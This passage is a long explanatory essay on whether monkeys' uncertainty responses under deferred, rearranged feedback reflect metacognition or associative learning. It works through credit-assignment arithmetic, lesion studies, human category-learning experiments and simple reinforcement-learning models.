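A learner could avoid the problem by treating all the trials in a block alike. Suppose it remembers all four stimuli until the block ends and credits each with the block's average outcome, counting a reward as 1 and a timeout as 0. After three rewards and a timeout, every stimulus gets 0.75, including the one that caused the timeout. But hard stimuli lead to more timeouts, so over many blocks a hard stimulus ends up with a lower average than an easy one.

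To see how much lower, assume that the learner answers every trial and that the experimenter draws each stimulus independently. Let *r*(*s*) be the learner's accuracy on stimulus *s*, *m* its mean accuracy over all stimuli, and *n* the number of trials in a block. When *s* appears, the learner can expect *r*(*s*) rewards from that trial and *m* from each of the other *n* − 1. Dividing the total by *n* gives the expected credit:

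credit(*s*) = *r*(*s*)/*n* + (*n* − 1)*m*/*n*

The second term is the same for every stimulus, so the ranking of the stimuli does not change, but the differences between them shrink by a factor of *n*.

With blocks of four and a mean accuracy of 0.80, an easy stimulus that the learner gets right 95 percent of the time receives a credit of 0.2375 + 0.60 = 0.8375. A hard one that it gets right half the time receives 0.125 + 0.60 = 0.725. The gap between them is 0.1125, compared with 0.45 under immediate feedback. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* used blocks of six with people, which would reduce the gap to 0.075.

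Computer scientists have studied the same problem because companies such as Apple protect privacy by reporting purchases to advertisers only as totals for groups of people. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) derives a general version of this formula and shows how to undo the dilution. In this example, the learner would multiply each credit by four and subtract three times the mean accuracy. For the easy stimulus, that gives 4 × 0.8375 − 3 × 0.80 = 0.95, which is its true accuracy. A learner that only needs to know which stimuli are worse can skip this step.

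Because outcomes vary by chance, the learner needs more of them to detect the smaller gap. As a rough standard, suppose it needs enough trials for the gap to be twice its standard error. That takes about 6 trials per stimulus with immediate feedback and about 25 with block averages. Covering 26 density bins at 25 trials each would take 650 trials, perhaps a few days' work for a macaque. The real number might be lower, since neighbouring densities look alike and a monkey could apply what he learned about one to the next.

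That fourfold slowdown reflects a general result. In *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, the number of examples needed to learn about individuals from group averages grows in proportion to group size, and that no method can avoid this in the hardest cases. For earlier methods, the guaranteed upper limit on that number grew with the square or cube of group size. Blocks of four therefore make learning about four times as slow for an efficient learner, and possibly much slower for an inefficient one.

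### Would such a learner decline the right trials?

Knowing which stimuli are hard helps only if the learner can also compare answering with declining, and averaging preserves that comparison too. With the payoffs invented for the dolphin (1 for a correct answer, −2 for a timeout, 0 for declining), answering is worth 0.85 on the easy stimulus and −0.50 on the hard one. Answering the other three trials in the block is worth 0.40 each on average if the learner's mean accuracy on them is 0.80.

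| Choice | Value with immediate feedback | Credit from the block average |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the easy stimulus | 0.85 | 0.5125 |
| Decline | 0 | 0.30 |
| Answer the hard stimulus | −0.50 | 0.175 |

Because the other trials in the block went fairly well, the learner credits declining with 0.30 that declining did not produce. It adds the same 0.30 to every other response, so with enough experience it would still answer the easy stimulus and decline the hard one, as it would with immediate feedback.

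The associative account still describes this learner, which has no sense of its own uncertainty. Its stored values are just closer together. Deferring feedback therefore can't rule out the whole associative account by itself.

### What rearranging the feedback adds

If the experimenters had deferred the feedback but kept it in trial order, a monkey who remembered the order of the boxes could have matched each outcome to its trial. The gap would then have stayed at 0.45. Delivering all the rewards first prevents this matching.

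Putting rewards first also makes the first outcome nearly uninformative. A learner might attribute that outcome only to the last stimulus before the feedback. The first outcome is a reward unless all four answers were wrong, so the chance of a reward is 1 − 0.05 × 0.2³ = 0.9996 if the last stimulus was easy and 1 − 0.50 × 0.2³ = 0.996 if it was hard. The difference is about 0.004, so this learner will judge nearly every final response to be a good one, even when the stimulus was hard.

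The end of the feedback is more informative. Suppose the learner instead credits the last stimulus according to whether the block ended without any timeout, which requires all four answers to be right. The chance of a block without timeouts is 0.95 × 0.8³ = 0.486 if the last stimulus was easy and 0.50 × 0.8³ = 0.256 if it was hard, a gap of about 0.23. An animal could plausibly notice whether there was a timeout, because 20 seconds with a buzzer is hard to miss.

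| What the learner credits to a stimulus | Easy | Hard | Gap | Credited trials needed with each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own outcome, straight away | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | About 6 |
| The block's average outcome | 0.8375 | 0.725 | 0.1125 | About 25 |
| The first outcome delivered | 0.9996 | 0.996 | 0.004 | About 1,350 |
| Whether the block ended without a timeout | 0.486 | 0.256 | 0.23 | About 33 |

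The last column uses the same standard of two standard errors. A larger gap doesn't always mean fewer trials. The gap of 0.23 is about twice the gap of 0.1125, but "no timeouts at all" is a noisier signal than an average of four outcomes, so the learner that uses it needs slightly more trials. The two learners that credit only the last stimulus also learn nothing from three of every four trials. The one that relies on the first outcome would have to see each stimulus about 5,400 times in all.

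A learner might also wrongly assume that the outcomes arrive in trial order, and so credit the first outcome to the first trial, the second to the second, and so on. The gaps for the four positions are then 0.004, 0.043, 0.173 and 0.230. Their average is 0.1125, the same as for the block-averaging learner. Rearrangement therefore still leaves this learner with information, but moves most of it to the last two positions in the block.

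These calculations illustrate what information the feedback contains, but they do not model a monkey's behavior. Real monkeys decline some trials, which shortens the list of outcomes. They also forget, and may forget the early trials of a block more than the late ones. Their accuracy changes as they learn. The calculations matter only if animals spread credit over several trials.

### Spread of effect

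The psychologist Edward Thorndike is best known for the law of effect, the principle that animals tend to repeat choices closely followed by reward. He also described a "spread of effect", in which a reward strengthens, at least a little, other choices made at about the same time, including some made after the reward.

Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, measured this in six macaques. In each session the monkeys chose repeatedly among three new pictures, each with its own chance of bringing a reward. The experimenters used a regression to separate the influence of each choice's own outcome from that of neighbouring trials' outcomes. Before surgery, a choice's own outcome mattered most in every monkey, but outcomes from neighbouring trials also had some effect.

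The experimenters then removed part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, in three of the monkeys. These animals became much worse at linking a reward to the choice that earned it, but the spread of effect was about as strong as before. As a result, if a lesioned monkey had chosen picture A many times and then tried picture B, a reward for B made him *more* likely to go back to A. He was apparently crediting the reward to the choice he had made most often lately.

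That is close to what the block-averaging learner does. When the chances of reward stayed fixed and were fairly high, the lesioned monkeys found the best picture about as quickly as the others. When the experimenters halved the chances, the lesioned monkeys were slower in the first 75 trials but no different from the others in the next 75. Blurred credit delayed their learning but did not prevent it. With three animals in each group, the lack of a later difference is only modest evidence that they fully caught up.

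Later work has weakened the anatomical part of this account. Klein-Flügge, Bongioanni and Rushworth (2022), in *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, report that monkeys can still adjust when the best choice changes if lesions spare the white matter near the orbitofrontal cortex. The older lesions may therefore have impaired monkeys partly by cutting connections between other areas. This matters less here than it does for neuroscientists, because the behaviour still shows that precise and blurred credit can be separated in a macaque.

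Healthy animals also show signs of both. Chau, Sallet and colleagues (2015) scanned macaques while they learned, in *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning*. Activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether a monkey would sensibly stay with a choice or switch, while activity in the amygdala reflected rewards that were irrelevant to the choice.

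In all these experiments, though, each outcome followed its own choice, and the spread of credit to other choices was weak compared with correct credit. No subject had to learn from a summary of four trials. It is reasonable to suspect that an intact monkey relies on imprecise credit when it cannot assign credit precisely, but the lesion results do not establish this.

### Learning when the reward comes one trial late

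A more direct test is to delay the feedback and see whether monkeys can still learn. In *Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) learn two-choice discriminations under displaced reinforcement*, Smith, Jackson and Church (2020) gave four macaques a series of tasks in which feedback for one trial came only after the monkey had seen and answered the next. The tasks had no uncertainty response. The monkeys only had to learn which of two answers was correct, and they did.

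The experimenters had expected the delay to disable a dominant form of associative learning. They suggested that the monkeys may have used another method, perhaps a more explicit one like the deliberate learning that people can describe in words.

The formula for block averages suggests a simpler possibility, that a monkey could learn from feedback that runs a trial late without working out the delay. Suppose he is still guessing, so that half his answers are right, and he credits each outcome equally to his last two responses. Each response then gets credit from its own outcome and from one unrelated outcome, as in a block of two. A correct response averages (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and a wrong one (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, a difference he can easily learn from. If he credited only his latest response, correct and wrong responses would both average 0.5 and he would learn nothing.

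The result counts against a learner that links each outcome only to the response just before it, but it does not show that the monkeys were reasoning about the delay. Pigeons, which researchers generally regard as slow associative learners, have also learned a task with feedback one trial late. They improved gradually and mostly levelled off at around 70 to 80 percent correct, which looks more like credit spread over neighbouring responses than the discovery of a rule. Pigeons might instead learn explicitly, but few people seem willing to draw that conclusion.

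Delay alone does not reliably prevent learning either. Rats avoid a flavour that preceded illness by several hours, though taste may be a special case, since poisonous food rarely makes an animal ill at once.

### Which associative learners the design excludes

Deferred and rearranged feedback effectively rules out a learner that links each outcome only to the response just before it, or one whose memory of a stimulus fades before the summary begins. This matters because the simplest associative explanation of the uncertainty response assumes learners like these.

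Deferring and rearranging feedback slows but does not stop a learner that spreads credit across all the responses in a block. It also does not weaken Crystal and Foote's explanation, in which the monkey learns the two main answers from easy trials and needs no feedback on the hard ones.

The results of the 2006 experiment count against block averaging more strongly than its design does. A block-averaging learner should still have declined Bin 13 more often than Bin 6, since averaging preserves their ranking, but the successful monkey did not. His persistent bias is also hard to explain by block averaging. For any one box, a right answer and a wrong answer differ by a full reward, or 0.25 after averaging over four trials. That is more than twice the 0.1125 difference between the easy and hard stimuli in the example. If he could learn from block averages which boxes to decline, he should have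 learned more easily that he was misclassifying some of them.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how early selective declining must appear in the experiment with lines and ellipses to count as transfer. The averaging learner needs to see each ellipse about 25 times, so a monkey that declined the right ellipses after seeing each one five times would be well ahead of it. But an averaging learner that generalised between similar ellipses might need fewer than 25.

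## Does deferring feedback switch off associative learning in people?

Deferring feedback may switch off associative learning in people, but only if they have a separate associative system for learning categories, and psychologists disagree about whether they do. The effect on performance is less controversial. When feedback comes only at the end of a block, people learn simple categories about as well as usual but some complicated ones much less well. Some psychologists think deferral disables associative learning but spares reasoning about rules. Others think it just makes learning harder, which matters more when the task is already hard.

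The answer affects how to interpret the monkey experiments. In *Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) learn two-choice discriminations under displaced reinforcement*, Smith's group wrote of "methods that disable associative learning", and some of the best evidence that such methods work comes from people.

### Three kinds of category

In the human experiments, people sort pictures into Category A or Category B and learn the categories from feedback. The pictures might be rectangles that vary in size and in how densely they are filled with green dots. Both features range from level 0 to 100.

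A one-dimensional category depends on a single feature. For example, every rectangle below size level 50 is an A and every larger one is a B, regardless of density.

A conjunction category depends on both features, but a person can still state the rule easily. For example, small, dense rectangles might be As and all others Bs.

In an information-integration category, people have to weigh the two features against each other. For example, a rectangle might be an A if its density level is higher than its size level. Size 40 with density 50 is an A, size 40 with density 30 is a B, and size 70 with density 80 is an A. No cut-off on size or density alone separates the categories. The rule is also hard to put into words, because size and density have no common unit and people don't naturally compare them.

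### Why deferral might block one system and spare another

The two-system view comes mainly from COVIS ("COmpetition between Verbal and Implicit Systems"), a theory that the psychologist F. Gregory Ashby and three colleagues proposed in 1998. On this theory, people have an explicit system that holds a rule in working memory, tries it out and replaces it if it fails. They also have an implicit system that gradually links stimuli to responses without any rule. One-dimensional and conjunction categories suit the explicit system, and information-integration categories suit the implicit one.

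The implicit system depends on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. After a correct answer, feedback triggers a release of dopamine, which strengthens the connections that were active when the person saw the picture and responded. This works only while those connections still carry some trace of the trial. According to *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?* (Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby, 2026), in many experiments a three-second delay impaired this kind of learning much more than learning that relies on working memory. Feedback after a block of six trials usually comes far later than that.

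The explicit system can learn despite the delay. Suppose a woman tries the rule "small rectangles are A" for six trials and then hears six tones that mean "correct". Someone guessing would hear that in only one block out of 64 on average, so she has good evidence for her rule. She doesn't need to know which tone belongs to which rectangle, because all six answers came from the same rule.

The implicit system learns much as the associative account assumes animals do. If deferring feedback disables this system in people, it might do the same in monkeys.

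### The 2014 experiment and the reply

In *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning* (2014), Smith, Boomer and colleagues used the method from the animal experiments with people. Each person learned either a one-dimensional or an information-integration category. They received feedback either after every trial or in a deferred and rearranged form after every six trials.

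Deferring feedback left one-dimensional learning intact but, according to Smith and colleagues, "qualitatively eliminated" information-integration learning. People given the information-integration task with deferred feedback used simple rules instead, which suited the task poorly. Smith and colleagues called this one of the strongest separations of explicit and implicit learning yet found.

A perfect learner would do equally well on both tasks, because the information-integration categories are the one-dimensional categories rotated by 45 degrees on a graph of size against density. People were also about equally accurate on both tasks with immediate feedback. Deferral therefore seemed to have affected a particular kind of learning and not simply the harder task.

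Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019), in *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems*, objected that the tasks differed in how many features people had to use. They added a conjunction category. Learning it requires two features, but COVIS assigns it to the explicit system. If COVIS is right, deferring feedback should impair that learning only a little.

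Le Pelley and colleagues used lines that varied in length and tilt. Deferring feedback harmed conjunction learning more than one-dimensional learning, and about as much as information-integration learning. They concluded that deferral is a problem for any task with high memory demands, such as the conjunction task, in which a learner must remember both features and which combinations belong in which category.

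Critics also dispute whether information-integration learning is implicit. In *Dissociable learning processes, associative theory, and testimonial reviews*, Wills, Edmunds and colleagues (2019) cited evidence that people readily report explicit strategies for these tasks. If so, poor performance under deferral could mean people struggle to work out a complicated strategy from a summary.

### Five further experiments

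Le Pelley's group had both added a new category and replaced rectangles with lines, so either change could have explained the new result. Charlotte Edmunds and three colleagues separated the two changes in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*. They ran five experiments on British university students, each with 600 trials, and measured accuracy over the last 100.

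In the deferred conditions, each block of six trials ended with a high tone for each correct answer, then a low tone and a four-second wait for each error. The experimenters excluded from the main analysis anyone who scored below 60 percent in the last 100 trials, reasoning that they had not learned the task.

| Experiment and stimuli | Category | Accuracy, immediate | Accuracy, deferred | Non-learners left out, immediate | Non-learners left out, deferred |
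|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dots | One-dimensional | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 |
| 1, dots | Information-integration | 0.82 | 0.71 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 24 |
| 2a, lines | Conjunction | 0.82 (both categories) | 0.71 (both categories) | 1 of 21 | 4 of 20 |
| 2a, lines | Information-integration | As above | As above | 0 of 20 | 7 of 21 |
| 2b, lines | Conjunction | 0.82 | 0.74 | 3 | 17 |
| 3a, dots | Conjunction | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
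| 3a, dots | Information-integration | 0.84 | 0.70 | 4 of 22 | 11 of 20 |
| 3b, dots | Conjunction | 0.75 | 0.72 | 2 of 24 | 6 of 25 |
| 3b, dots | Information-integration | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 24 |

(Experiment 2b tested 86 people in total.)

Experiment 1 replicated the 2014 result. Experiments 2a and 2b replicated the finding in the reply to it, as deferring feedback harmed conjunction learning with lines about as much as it harmed information-integration learning. Both groups' findings were therefore real.

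Experiments 3a and 3b used the conjunction and information-integration categories with the dot-filled rectangles. Deferral now lowered information-integration learners' performance by 12 to 14 percentage points and conjunction learners' by only 3 or 4, a drop that was not statistically significant. Both tasks had the same number of relevant features, so that number cannot be the whole explanation. But COVIS does not predict that replacing lines with dots should matter, and Edmunds and colleagues concluded that neither side can easily explain the full set of results.

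The number of people excluded is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. In Experiment 3a, more than half of the information-integration learners with deferred feedback failed to reach 60 percent, so their average of 0.70 comes from nine people. If the eleven excluded learners averaged 0.55, the average for everyone would be about 0.62, so the exclusions probably make deferral look less harmful than it was. The failures were also less consistent than the averages. Under deferral, far more people failed the information-integration task than the conjunction task in Experiment 3a, but the reverse was true in Experiment 3b. The main pattern held when the experimenters used a different exclusion rule.

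### What people were probably learning

A person can score 0.71 on an information-integration task without combining the features, so that score does not by itself show partial success at integration. In Experiment 1, the average size in each category was 10 levels from the midpoint, with a standard deviation of about 13.6. Someone who ignored density and called every rectangle below size 50 an A would be right about 77 percent of the time (Φ(10/13.6)), compared with almost 100 percent for a perfect learner.

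The people with deferred feedback did slightly worse than this simple rule would have. That fits the 2014 claim that they had fallen back on one-dimensional rules, though people who had half learned the right categories might score the same. Psychologists often try to identify such strategies by fitting boundaries to each person's answers. Edmunds and colleagues decided against this because recent work had found that it often misidentifies people's strategies.

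The same calculation makes the conjunction results in Experiments 3a and 3b weaker evidence for COVIS. A person who used size alone would get about 95 percent of the As and the large Bs right, but only 5 percent of the small, sparse Bs, which made up a third of the B category. If As and Bs were equally common, she would score 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05)/3 = 0.80. The conjunction learners averaged less than this, 0.76 and 0.75, even with immediate feedback.

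So many of them may have used a single feature and never learned the conjunction. If so, these experiments mostly show again that deferral spares one-dimensional learning. Edmunds and colleagues raised this possibility because dot-filled rectangles are visually complex and people may struggle to see which features matter. But they also noted that the rectangles should then have pushed information-integration learners towards a single feature too. With immediate feedback, those learners scored 0.84 and 0.82, well above the roughly 0.75 they would have scored using size or density alone.

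They could have done this with another single feature, the total number of dots. In Experiments 3a and 3b, the information-integration As tended to be small or sparse and the Bs large or dense, so Bs usually had more dots. Someone who judged only the number of dots would be right about 94 percent of the time, close to the best possible score of about 95 percent. Le Pelley's group had worried about a hidden feature of this sort. Relying on the number of dots would explain why people found this task easier than the conjunction task when feedback was immediate. It would not explain why deferring feedback hurt performance so much, because "more dots" is as simple a rule as "larger". Perhaps people need immediate feedback to notice that the number of dots matters, but nobody has shown this.

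### Is the learning blocked or only slower?

The COVIS account centres on the delay in deferred feedback, but not knowing which trial each outcome belongs to would slow almost any learner. The block-averaging learner would learn about as much from 600 trials in blocks of six as from 100 trials with immediate feedback, so its learning could easily appear to have been switched off.

Deferred feedback may have slowed learning even in the one-dimensional task. In Experiment 1, people with deferred feedback were clearly less accurate over the first 100 trials but had caught up by the end. The experimenters had not planned this comparison and have not repeated it, but the result fits the idea that deferral slows all learning and that an easy task leaves enough time to recover.

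Experiments that delay each outcome by a few seconds, without mixing outcomes from different trials, are a better test of whether timing matters. Several found that the delay harmed information-integration learning more than one-dimensional learning. However, Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, found that this difference disappeared when the screen showed a fixed pattern during the delay. If the only problem were that dopamine arrived too late, changing the picture on the screen should not have helped. Some of the harm may come from seeing something during the delay that interferes with memory of the stimulus.

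Crossley and colleagues found evidence against the other half of the theory, which holds that one-dimensional learning is purely explicit. They told students which feature mattered and how it determined the category, for instance that thick bars were A and thin bars were B. The students had to learn only where the cut-off lay. Those who waited 3.5 seconds for feedback took longer to learn it than those who waited half a second. A longer pause between trials made no difference. The experimenters concluded that people learn a cut-off at least partly by associating stimuli with responses, even when they are following a rule they could state.

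In a companion experiment, students had to discover which of six features mattered. Each feature had only two values, so there was no cut-off to learn. Crossley and colleagues found no significant effect of delay, but with 17 people in each group, they could have missed a real one. The delayed group solved fewer problems, and the difference was close to significant (*p* = 0.06).

The cut-off result is also fragile. The experimenters excluded 16 of the 58 students they had assigned to groups, assuming that such slow learners had not been paying attention, and the effect disappears if those students are included. If the result held up, it would help explain the earlier literature, because previous experiments nearly always put the cut-off exactly midway between the categories, where people can find it without feedback.

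### What this means for the monkeys

The Sparse-Dense task has one relevant feature, density, so it is the kind of task that deferral harms least in people. Supporters and critics of COVIS would therefore both expect a monkey to go on sorting boxes sensibly under deferred feedback. Supporters can attribute this to a switch to something like an explicit rule, and critics can attribute it to the task being easy. The human experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because the strongest evidence that deferral disables associative learning comes from information-integration tasks, which the monkeys in the uncertainty experiments were not doing.

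It is also unclear whether macaques have an explicit system like the human one, though they do find one-dimensional categories easier. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, describe a comparison in which macaques were right 90 percent of the time on a one-dimensional task and 67 percent on an information-integration task, over the first 600 trials of whichever task they did second. Pigeons learned both kinds of category equally well. This suggests that macaques, unlike pigeons, can concentrate on one feature and ignore the other.

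But an animal can concentrate on one feature without having a rule. A person who has learned that small rectangles are As can immediately apply this to rectangles of an unfamiliar density. Macaques appeared to do the same when they got feedback after every trial. *The transfer of category knowledge by Macaques (Macaca mulatta) and humans* (2018) tested people and two macaques with occasional unfamiliar stimuli that were never followed by direct feedback. People applied their one-dimensional rules to these stimuli flawlessly, but the monkeys did not. Two monkeys are weak evidence about the species, but the result suggests that their learning was more closely tied to the training stimuli than people's was. If so, a macaque's success under deferred feedback is not good evidence that it was using an explicit rule.

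If learning a cut-off requires prompt feedback, the successful monkey's persistent bias in the Sparse-Dense task is unsurprising. The true boundary was in the middle of the range, where a person would probably have found it unaided, so the monkey may also have been worse than people at locating the middle.

Even if deferred feedback completely blocked new associative learning, old associations would remain. In one set of experiments that Smith and colleagues describe, people learned categories with immediate feedback and then moved to deferred feedback, and they kept what they knew about familiar stimuli. This included people who had learned information-integration categories, which are learned by association according to COVIS. Crystal and Foote's explanation of why the monkeys declined trials requires only old associations of this kind.

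These experiments tested whether people could learn which of two answers was correct, and none of them included an uncertainty response. They are therefore relevant to how a monkey might learn "S" and "D", but they give no direct evidence about why he declines trials.

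## Can a simple reinforcement learner reproduce the monkeys' results?

A simple reinforcement learner with no sense of its own uncertainty can decline hard trials that it has encountered only under deferred feedback. Le Pelley showed this by simulation in 2012, in response to the experiment in which monkeys moved from judging density to judging lines and ellipses. His result refutes the claim that only metacognition could produce the monkeys' behaviour, but it does not show that the monkeys learned the way the simulated learner did.

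### How such a learner works

Le Pelley's model is a reinforcement learner, which adjusts its choices according to reward and penalty. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes it as keeping registers that link stimuli to responses. The model updates these registers over trials to reflect the rewards and penalties that followed each response, and uses them to choose. Le Pelley reported that it accounts for the key findings of the 2010 experiment and for several other results that researchers had considered a problem for associative models.

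The main puzzle is how feedback on easy trials could lead an animal to decline hard ones. A small learner built from standard components illustrates one way this could happen. Its values are invented, and it is not a copy of Le Pelley's model.

Suppose line lengths run from 0 to 100, and "short" is correct below 50. The learner gets immediate feedback only on lines of length 0 and 100. It stores a value for each answer at each of those lengths, and all the values start at zero. After each outcome, the value of the answer it gave moves a tenth of the way towards that outcome:

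new value = old value + 0.1 × (outcome − old value)

Food counts as 1 and a timeout as −2, as in the dolphin example. The value of an answer is 0.1 after it has been correct once and 0.19 after it has been correct twice. With enough experience, the value of the right answer at each end approaches 1 and the value of the wrong answer approaches −2.

For any other line, the learner multiplies an answer's stored value at each of the two ends by *e* to the power −(distance / 20), then adds the results. What it learned about very short lines therefore counts much more at length 10 than at length 50. It then makes the response with the highest value. Declining earns no reward or penalty, so its value stays at zero. Deferred feedback doesn't change the stored values, which is the simplest assumption for a learner that cannot tell which response led to which outcome.

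| Line length | Value of "short" | Value of "long" | Value of declining | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | −1.99 | 0 | "short" |
| 20 | 0.33 | −0.72 | 0 | "short" |
| 40 | 0.04 | −0.22 | 0 | "short" |
| 45 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0 | declines |
| 50 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | declines |

The results are symmetric for lines longer than 50, so the learner declines everything between about 43 and 57, even though it has never had a timeout for a line in that range. At length 50, the answer "short" gains some value from the food it brought with very short lines and loses some from the timeouts it brought with very long ones. Each timeout counts twice as much as each piece of food, so both answers are worth less than doing nothing.

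So immediate feedback on easy trials can generalise to produce declining on hard ones. This version is also less fragile than the earlier example with lines, in which the monkey needed a constant pull towards declining and stopped declining altogether if its learning spread too far. This learner needs no such pull, and wider spread only widens the range of lines it declines. With 10 in place of 20 in the formula, it declines lines from about 47 to 53, and with 40, from about 36 to 64.

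### What the learner needs

As in the dolphin example, declining a trial for no reward is worthwhile only if the penalty of a timeout outweighs the benefit of food. This is plausible for the monkeys, because a 20-second timeout takes as long as six or seven trials if each trial lasts about 3 seconds, as it did for the capuchins.

The learner must also have made mistakes on the easy lines. Once the right answer has a value near 1, the value of the wrong one has to fall below −1 before both answers have negative values for the middle lines. With these settings, that takes seven errors at each end. A learner that always chose the answer with the higher value would switch after a single timeout and never make seven errors, so the learner has to respond at random some of the time.

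A monkey new to lines could easily make that many errors while learning which icon meant "short". The successful monkey in the 2006 experiment is harder to explain this way, because he already knew what "S" and "D" meant and probably got nearly all the extreme boxes right. His fear of timeouts would have had to come from an earlier range of densities.

An experimenter could test this by teaching monkeys the easy lines without errors, perhaps by offering only the correct icon at first, and then introducing the hard lines under deferred feedback. The learner above would have no timeouts to generalise from, so both answers would be worth 0.08 at length 50 and it would answer. A monkey that already used the uncertainty response to report doubt should still decline. Declining would rule out this learner, but not every associative learner, since one with a lasting habit of choosing the uncertainty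 response could also decline.

Selective declining in the first few blocks would not distinguish the two accounts, because the learner in the example declines the first hard line it sees, as an animal that monitored its uncertainty might. It would be evidence against a learner that slowly works out which lines are hard from block averages. Unless something else changes its stored values, the learner in the example should keep declining the same lines as long as the feedback stays deferred. A monkey whose declining became steadily more selective over many blocks would need a different explanation.

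### Would the declines centre on the subjective breakpoint?

The 2008 observer could not explain why the successful monkey's declines centred on his own breakpoint, Bin 9, rather than on the boxes he got wrong most often. The declines of a learner that generalises from the two ends do centre on its own breakpoint, wherever that is. With the same payoffs, it declines a box whenever the pull towards "S" from the sparse end and the pull towards "D" from the dense end are within a factor of two of each other. These boxes centre on the point where the two pulls are equal, which is also where the learner switches from one answer to the other.

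The learner's breakpoint would fall at Bin 9 only if learning spread about twice as far from the dense end, 17 bins away, as from the sparse end, 8 bins away. The learner would then usually call Bin 13 boxes dense, as the monkey did. With some noise in its perception, it would also decline Bins 6 and 13 about equally often. Deferred feedback would not correct the error. The learner would therefore reproduce the most striking result of the 2006 experiment without monitoring uncertainty, but only if learning spread this unevenly.

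Animals' perception of quantity may independently explain that lopsidedness. They tend to perceive quantities by ratio, so 200 and 400 pixels seem as far apart as 400 and 800. Suppose the sparsest box had 200 pixels, the densest had 800 and the bins rose in equal steps of 24 pixels. The true boundary would be at 500 pixels, but the perceived midpoint would be at 400, which is very close to Bin 9. An animal that had feedback only on the extremes would then call too many boxes dense. The fourfold range is invented, and the effect disappears if the bins rise by equal ratios.

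### The behavioural economic model

Perception by ratio is one assumption of a model that three sceptical psychologists had applied to these experiments before Le Pelley. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, call it the behavioural economic model. They had developed it to explain how animals judge time. In the model, an animal perceives a stimulus with some error and uses its experience with similar impressions to choose the response with the highest expected payoff.

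They tested it on an experiment by Foote and Crystal in which rats heard sounds lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and judged them short or long, with the boundary at 4 seconds. A correct answer earned a full reward and an error earned nothing. Declining always earned half the full reward.

At first the model never declined. Even at the boundary, the better answer is right at least half the time, so on average it yields at least as much food as declining. Jozefowiez and colleagues solved this by adding risk aversion, which is common in animals. Many animals prefer a certain two units of food to an even chance of one or three. In the model, an amount *A* of food is worth *A* to the power *c*. When *c* is below 1, doubling the food less than doubles its worth.

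The model fit the rats' data best with *c* at 0.46. Half the food was then worth about 73 percent as much as all of it (0.5 to the power 0.46), so the model declined whenever its chance of being right fell below 73 percent. The fit also implied very noisy perception. A 4-second sound would seem to last between about 2.7 and 5.8 seconds roughly two thirds of the time.

The model met both of the standard criteria for metacognition. It declined hard trials more often than easy ones, and it was more accurate when it chose to answer than when it had to. But it declined the easiest sounds less often than the rats did. The option to decline also improved the model's accuracy at every duration, but improved the rats' accuracy only on the hardest sounds. Jozefowiez and colleagues considered these mismatches irrelevant to their main point, and they are right that a model can refute a criterion without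 fitting the data perfectly. The mismatches are still a reason to doubt that the rats were doing exactly what the model does.

The model was less successful at reproducing results on memory. In an experiment by the psychologist Robert Hampton, monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then either took a test on it or declined. They declined more often after longer delays. The model also declined more often as the delay grew, but only up to a point, after which it declined less often. It represented forgetting as noise that grew with the delay. With enough noise, a remembered stimulus was likely to land far from the middle range, and the model answered confidently when that happened.

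Jozefowiez and colleagues fixed this by letting the model take account of the length of the delay. It could then learn that any answer after a long delay was less likely to be rewarded. One objection is that Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the new delays, too few to learn a separate rule for each. Jozefowiez and colleagues replied that both monkeys had already had long training with two delays and could have generalised from it. They also noted that one monkey was no more accurate on the tests it chose to take than on those it had to take, as if it had been relying on the delay alone. Their account is reasonable for that monkey but less convincing for the other, because they changed the model after the result was known, and many models can be made to fit a known result.

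The model's predictions for a new task depend on how similar it is to the old one. The model can transfer the uncertainty response from one range of densities to another, and perhaps from density to length if learning generalizes between the two. Jozefowiez and colleagues admitted that the model might fail where such generalization is implausible, as in a pair of studies in which monkeys learned to express confidence about a perceptual task and then did so about a memory task.

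### Is deferred reinforcement beside the point?

In a companion comment, *Reinforcement and Metacognition* (2009), Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti addressed the deferred-feedback experiment. Smith and colleagues had argued that rewarding the uncertainty response, or giving immediate feedback, makes the results too easy to explain associatively. Jozefowiez and colleagues called these concerns unfounded.

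It gives the example of a quiz show contestant who can win $1,000 by naming the football team that won a cup final. There are two possible answers, and a wrong one costs nothing. She can also say "don't know" and win nothing. Even if she knows that she has no idea, she should guess, because a guess is worth $500 on average. So an animal with perfect metacognition would not use the uncertainty response unless it had some incentive.

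The required incentive depends on her attitude to risk. If she is indifferent to risk, "don't know" must pay more than $500. If she were as risk-averse as the model's rats, about $222 would be enough.

However, the contestant faces no penalty, whereas the monkeys could avoid timeouts by declining. Smith and colleagues can therefore accept that declining needs an incentive while still removing direct rewards for it. Jozefowiez and colleagues would count the avoided timeout as reinforcement, and neither side seems to lose anything by agreeing on this.

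Their comment on deferral is harder to accept. They argued that it "simply impairs the correlation" between an animal's real accuracy and its use of the uncertainty response. They cited the successful monkey, who declined some boxes he usually got right as often as others he usually got wrong. But that mismatch let the experimenters check whether he was following his record of rewards.

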